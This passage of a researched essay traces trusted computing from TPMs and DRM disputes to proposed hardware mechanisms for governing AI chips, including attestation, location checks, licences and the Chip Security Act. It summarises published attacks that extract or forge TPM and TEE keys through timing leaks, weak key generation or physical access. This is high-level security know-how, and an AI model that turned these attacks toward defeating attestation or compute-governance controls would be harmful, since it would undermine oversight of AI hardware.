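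Germany's government sided with owners. Its economics ministry had brought supporters and critics together at a Berlin conference by the time of Anderson's 2003 FAQ. In an August 2012 position paper, the government demanded that owners have full control over the trusted-computing functions of their devices. It wanted manufacturers to deliver these functions switched off, and owners to be able to switch them off again later without losing other functions. A year later, its information-security agency, the BSI, warned that using Windows 8 with TPM 2.0 meant a loss of control over the operating system and the hardware. The agency was especially concerned about government offices and critical infrastructure. It was partly worried about sovereignty, because the companies that could change the rules were mostly American.

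### What became of the predictions

Microsoft never released NGSCB in the form it had announced. It scaled the project back in 2004 and 2005, and the main part to reach customers was BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows Vista, which uses the TPM to protect the owner's data from thieves. Few owners had activated their TPMs by 2010, so Anderson's date of 2008 was much too early. Software companies did move many customers from buying programs to renting them, as he had expected, but they did so through online accounts.

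Copy protection developed largely without the TPM, though other PC hardware did come to enforce studios' rules against the owner. Music shops mostly gave up copy protection, and in 2009 Apple removed it from the songs it sold. Video services put DRM modules into web browsers and, for their best picture quality, often rely on protected hardware in processors and graphics chips and on encrypted links to the screen. Playing an Ultra HD Blu-ray disc on a PC required SGX, a protected area in Intel's processors that Intel later dropped from its consumer chips.

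In a 2015 note added to his essay, Stallman wrote that TPMs had failed as a basis for DRM and were not dangerous. By 2022 he had reversed this view, because TPM 2.0 supported remote attestation properly and phone apps were already using similar checks.

Games now come closest to what the critics described. Riot Games has required TPM 2.0 and secure boot for Valorant on Windows 11 since 2021, and Activision did the same for Call of Duty: Black Ops 7 in 2025. The requirement is meant to prevent cheating, which Schoen had said would be impossible to prevent with his override. Many players want this restriction because it protects them from other players, but anyone who wants to keep the TPM switched off cannot play.

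Microsoft is also starting to use the TPM against unlicensed copies of Windows. Many organisations run a server that activates Windows on all their machines, and attackers have exploited fake or cloned versions of these servers, according to the Windows IT Pro Blog's *Microsoft Strengthening Key Management Service*. Microsoft will require a genuine server to prove its identity and condition with a TPM, and TechSpot reports that the requirement will start with the next release of Windows Server. According to Notebookcheck, the current version has only shown administrators whether their server is ready since August 2026. The check applies to the activation server and not to each PC, so it is much narrower than the lockout of pirated software that Anderson predicted.

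### Can a TPM resist attack?

The TPM's designers left physical protection to manufacturers, but certification has since become more demanding. Most discrete TPMs now have a certificate under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which laboratories test products against a published list of requirements. The TCG's list for PC TPMs includes resistance to physical tampering, tested against an attacker of "moderate" ability, one step below the highest grade. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) points out that the list also covers side channels, including timing. A certificate therefore means that a laboratory tried to break a product within certain limits and failed, though someone else might still succeed.

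In 2017 a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found a flaw, known as ROCA, in chips from Infineon. An RSA key depends on two large random prime numbers, and Infineon's software chose them from far too small a set. For the shortest keys the team studied, each prime should have contained about 256 bits of randomness but had only 99. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker could work out the private key from the public key alone, without touching the device. The researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit TPM key would cost about $40,000 in rented computing at worst and half that on average.

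The flawed software was in certified products, and Nemec and colleagues estimated that at least tens of millions of devices, including identity cards, contained it. They found it in 10 of the 41 laptop models they examined. By the time CRoCS published *Public disclosure*, Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu had released updates. But the manufacturer sets a TPM's endorsement key permanently, and Nemec and colleagues thought some organisations would have to replace whole laptops. Anyone who worked out the endorsement key could create attestation keys outside the TPM and have a verifier accept them.

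Two years later, Moghimi and colleagues reported flaws in TPMs whose signing time varied slightly with a secret number. Someone who timed enough signatures could calculate the signing key. With administrator access to a computer, they recovered a key from Intel's firmware TPM after about 1,300 signatures, in under two minutes. Recovering a key from a certified STMicroelectronics chip took fewer than 40,000 signatures. They also recovered the key of a server that used Intel's firmware TPM by timing 45,000 logins over a local network.

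Moghimi and colleagues estimated that hundreds of thousands of PCs had such TPMs. Intel traced its flaw to an outdated version of its own cryptographic library and released a fix in November 2019, nine months after the researchers reported it. STMicroelectronics gave the researchers a corrected chip, which resisted the attack. A laboratory had certified the original chip under requirements that explicitly covered timing attacks.

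*faulTPM* (2023) describes a physical attack on AMD's firmware TPM. With specialised equipment and two to three hours at the machine, the researchers extracted everything the TPM held, regardless of the passwords or PCR values protecting it. They demonstrated the attack on AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors and published their code and data so that others could retrace the work without the hardware. AMD replied that its processors' security is typically not meant to prevent physical attacks, and pointed to protections in future products. It offered no fix like Intel's for machines already in use.

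In August 2026 AMD announced that two more flaws affected its firmware TPMs. Security researchers at Intel had found them in the reference code that the TCG publishes to help companies build TPMs. One flaw could cause a TPM to attest to a key that was not inside it. The other was a timing leak that could reveal secrets encrypted to the endorsement key. The CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) explains that both could let an attacker forge attestations, and that exploiting either requires privileged access to the TPM.

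Both flaws affect every revision of the code up to version 184, published in 2025, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) on the first and *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026) on the second. CERT listed AMD and Intel as affected but had no answer yet for most of the 37 vendors on its list. Mistakes in shared code reach many products, as in 2023, when Quarkslab found two other flaws in this code that affected every virtualisation product the company tested and some hardware TPMs.

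AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists corrections for dozens of processor families. AMD had sent most of these corrections to computer makers between May and July, but owners must wait for the makers to pass them on. The Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) warns that such updates are rare and hard to deploy at scale, and that some TPMs may let an attacker reinstall the old firmware. It advises organisations to assume that any TPM might be affected. A verifier would normally use attestation to check that a computer has installed an update, but here the fault is in the component that signs the report. Some newer TPMs can address this problem with keys tied to their firmware version, so that a corrected TPM has a new key.

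These cases support Safford's claim that a TPM is a poor defence against its owner. Exploiting the 2026 flaws requires privileged access, which an outsider must break into the computer to get but the owner normally has already, along with the machine and unlimited time. In its reply to *faulTPM*, AMD took a position similar to Safford's in 2002, that the design is largely not meant to stop an attacker with tools and physical access.

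But attacks by owners and attacks by outsiders are harder to separate than Safford thought. He counted timing analysis among the local attacks that the chip was not designed to resist, and he wrote that no virus could steal a private key from it. Moghimi and colleagues used timing analysis to steal private keys with software alone, in one case over a network. ROCA required no access to the chip. Outsiders may later find a way to exploit a weakness that designers accepted because they thought only the owner could use it.

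The damage also depends on what the TPM protects. A thief who spends three hours extracting the key to a stolen laptop's disk gets the data on one laptop. But if an owner uses an extracted key to obtain a film and removes its protection, anyone can copy the film. Microsoft's engineers called this problem "break once, run everywhere". A defence good enough for most laptops can therefore still be useless for DRM.

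## Attestation in proposals to govern AI chips

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find, count and withhold than data or software. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a small number of governments could require almost all of these chips to include a new function.

Policy researchers call such functions hardware-enabled mechanisms. These mechanisms would report on or restrict the use of AI hardware, for three proposed purposes. A chip could help its owner prove a claim about a workload, such as that a training run stayed below an agreed size. It could show roughly where it is, which would expose smuggling. Or it could run only with a current licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the amount of computation and the cluster's configuration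 and location among the things that chips could report.

### What the proposals take from the TCG

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that widely used chips already have much of what is needed to govern AI chips. Its examples include the iPhone's block on installing unauthorised apps, Google's remote checks on its data-centre chips, and the use of TPMs to stop cheating in games.

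CNAS proposes its own security module for AI chips rather than a TPM. The module would check that the chip has current firmware and, where the rules require one, a current licence. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from working. A TPM could supply the evidence for this decision but could not enforce it. CNAS also concedes that manufacturers do not usually design commercial versions of these technologies to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

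FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"), a design by James Petrie and colleagues, puts a second processor between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can monitor the instructions and data that pass through. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says a tamper-proof enclosure would surround this processor, which would wipe its secrets or permanently disable the chip if someone broke in. Nobody has published how much routing all of a chip's traffic this way would slow the chip.

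Petrie and colleagues recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open designs for a root of trust, for the second processor so that outsiders can inspect how it works. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed together, implements the specifications for DICE, the TCG's standard for very small devices. OpenTitan derives its keys according to an open profile of DICE. FlexHEG would therefore use the TCG's method of tying a device's identity to its software, but the rules and the power to enforce them would be new.

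### How a data-centre GPU attests

Cloud customers use a trusted execution environment (TEE) to keep their data from the company that runs the machine. In AI governance, a developer would use one to keep its model secret from a regulator, and the regulator would rely on it for evidence the developer could not fake. The TEE could run an agreed program on the developer's secret data and sign only the result. Ansari suggests that this method might show that a model had passed a particular safety test, or that its developer had not trained it on a prohibited dataset.

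TEEs began in ordinary processors. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's later TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Most AI training happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), which need their own protection. The H100 was Nvidia's first data-centre GPU with a TEE.

Nvidia fuses a unique key into each H100 at the factory. When the GPU starts, it checks its firmware for a valid Nvidia signature and measures what it loads. A TEE on the server's main processor then requests a signed report from the GPU, as a verifier does from a TPM. The verifier checks the report against Nvidia's certificates and against reference values that Nvidia publishes in a format the TCG defined. If everything matches, the two processors set up an encrypted connection, and the customer's model and data can move to the GPU.

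An attestation report identifies the GPU and its firmware but doesn't describe the computation the GPU performed. Proving the size of a training run would also require trusted software or hardware to count the operations. The H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware can reach them. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for metering and the least secure against a dishonest owner.

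The H100's protection initially covered one GPU at a time. Nvidia's newer hardware can protect several GPUs together, so the earlier finding Ansari repeats, that GPU TEEs cannot work across several chips, is out of date. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the traffic between GPUs in a server, and in January 2026 Nvidia presented the Vera Rubin NVL72 as its first system to protect a whole rack of 72 GPUs. A large training run can use tens of thousands of GPUs, so a verifier would still have to combine reports from hundreds of racks and establish that they belonged to the same run. Common formats would make this easier. In August 2026 TRACE, an attestation standard for AI workloads, moved to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects.

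### Chips that never report

Suppose a developer declares 1,000 chips, and each one attests that it has performed 10^21 operations, about a month's work for an H100 at typical efficiency. The reports add up to 10^24 operations. If the developer also has 250 undeclared chips, each doing the same amount of work, the true total is 1.25 × 10^24, and the reports omit a fifth of it although every report is valid. If an agreement set the limit at 1.1 × 10^24, the developer would appear to comply while exceeding it.

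To find the missing chips, the verifier needs a register of who owns which chips, kept from the factory onwards, and some way to look for chips that are not on it. Better cryptography cannot replace these. Ansari notes that electricity use can reveal a large cluster, but power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Inspectors can count chips in a building they know about. CNAS likewise says that its mechanisms would need ownership tracking and some form of inspection.

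### Location and licences

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number and times the signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to travel both ways, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Its owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not closer. The method depends on chips that sign much faster than the TPMs Parno considered.

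Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The method still relies on the chip to keep its key secret, because a smuggler who extracted the key could leave a copy in the approved country to answer for the chip.

Under a licensing scheme, the chip would periodically need a new signed permission from its manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS compares this to the product keys that unlock commercial software. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, described a version in which a GPU would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expired. They compared it to Intel On Demand, through which customers pay to unlock features already in their processors.

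Petrie has also proposed spreading the enforcement across the chip. About 10,000 small security blocks would each control a piece of essential circuitry and stop it if the licence ran out. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so together they would use about 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of a single processor, as in FlexHEG. But a single processor is easier to enclose than blocks exposed all over the chip.

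### How close the technology is

In January 2024 CNAS estimated that leading chip companies could secure the hardware adequately in 18 months to four years. Ansari repeats this range and adds four years for the new chips to become sufficiently widespread, but takes both figures from the CNAS report, so they are not independent estimates. The timeline begins only when companies commit to the work.

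In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, while "requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari gave some mechanisms different ratings for different versions. The table shows the most relevant mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
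| Register of advanced chips | Near-term |
| Location checks by signal delay, in software | Near-term |
| Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
| Attestation of AI workloads with TEEs | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Approval of training runs by several parties' keys | Speculative |

Most of the mechanisms that are ready rely on administration or inspection. The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would need most are the least developed, and Ansari worries that they could be ready too late, since they depend on a few countries continuing to dominate chipmaking.

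### Attacks on trusted execution environments

The remaining work may be hard, judging by the record of TEEs in ordinary processors. Researchers repeatedly broke Intel's SGX with attacks such as Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. Many of these attacks worked through software, and Intel could fix or reduce the problem with updates.

Since 2025 researchers have shown that physical access can defeat newer TEEs as well. In *TEE.fail* (2025), a team mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted attestation keys from up-to-date Intel servers using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Anyone with such a key can forge reports from an unprotected machine. The attack also undermined Nvidia's GPU attestation, because a GPU's report is of little use if an attacker can forge the processor's report on the rest of the server. Intel and AMD replied, much as AMD had about its firmware TPM, that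 they do not design these products to resist such physical attacks.

That limit is reasonable for a cloud company with guarded buildings and a reputation to protect, but it is a serious gap if the company itself is under suspicion, since it has the machines, the staff and plenty of time.

### Is this DRM again?

The security researcher Chris Rohlf objected in 2024 that these designs are conceptually like DRM, because both put a secret in a device and hand the device to the person who wants to get around it. Rohlf warned that one general flaw would defeat every chip. ROCA, the flaw in Infineon's chips, shows that even certified security hardware can have such a flaw.

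The comparison fits some attacks better than others. Nobody can copy an unlocked GPU the way they can copy an extracted film, so an owner would have to open and alter thousands of GPUs to train a large model. But a software flaw or a leaked master key would remove this obstacle. CNAS's module would force owners to install patches, which would help against a newly discovered flaw. However, an owner who had already taken control of the module could ignore the patches.

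Advocates also reply that the hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable if someone can inspect it. Film studios cannot inspect the devices in every customer's home, but most advanced AI chips go to a small number of large buyers, who keep them in data centres. A tamper-evident chip would show an inspector that someone had opened it. CNAS thinks this could be secure enough where occasional inspections are possible. Ansari also prefers tamper evidence to tamper-proofing, and compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency's verification of nuclear agreements.

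Whether this reply works depends on who owns the chips. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A cloud company that must obey local law, or a country that has signed a treaty, may secretly want to cheat but still has to let inspectors in. Smugglers don't have to, so smuggled chips would have to resist attack without the help of inspections, perhaps in a government laboratory. Rohlf's comparison holds in that case. Yet CNAS named export controls as an especially promising early use.

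### Who holds the keys

A licensing scheme gives whoever signs the licences the power to shut down other people's computers. Owner override, Schoen's remedy for PCs, would not work here because owners could then license themselves. CNAS says its mechanisms need no secret monitoring or back doors, and it wants owners to know about the restrictions from the start. This would avoid secrecy, but owners would still depend on the licensor's goodwill.

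China's internet regulator raised this concern in July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches. The following week, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that they should never have them, because hackers would exploit them and customers would lose trust in American technology. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Germany's BSI had made a similar complaint about TPM 2.0.

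Petrie and colleagues suggest that a licence could require the approval of all, or a majority, of an agreed group of governments, so that no single country could switch off another's chips. Ansari points out that nobody has built such a system or settled what happens when one of the governments does not respond. A unanimity rule would let any member shut down the chips by refusing to sign, and majority rule would let a bloc do so. Ansari considers remote disablement politically speculative, whatever its technical prospects, because many states would not accept it.

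### The Chip Security Act

Congress has so far focused on where chips are located. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version the same month, as Transformer reported in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Transformer also reported that the agency enforcing export controls had too few resources to track smuggled chips through a long chain of countries and companies.

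The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 does not prescribe one method for detecting diverted chips. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can, as far as practicable, reliably show whether someone has diverted them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that periodic audits of the buyer's premises would count as such a mechanism. The department could therefore comply without any attestation by the chip. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that owners could move chips before a scheduled audit, which is why nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits.

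The act would not create operating licences. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the draft bill prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process and postponed other measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, questioned whether even location checks would work, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill and former chip designer, said Nvidia's staff had told him in technical discussions that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, cites Nvidia's statement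 that software location checks are "technically feasible to develop" and says prototypes already run on the H100. The association's doubts are more convincing about whether the checks would be reliable worldwide than about whether they can work at all.

By early December 2026 the act was close to passing. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, supported it for the first time on 3 December, along with other restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that leaders had needed only Scott's approval to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The defence bill was not yet law on 4 December. The Chinese government had condemned the package in July,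 according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

Nvidia has begun tracking its chips before the law requires it. On 30 November it announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for US government audits. Nvidia had launched the software a year earlier as a monitoring tool for customers.

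Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster planned to go further and stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. A chip would have to pass a licence check before it could connect.
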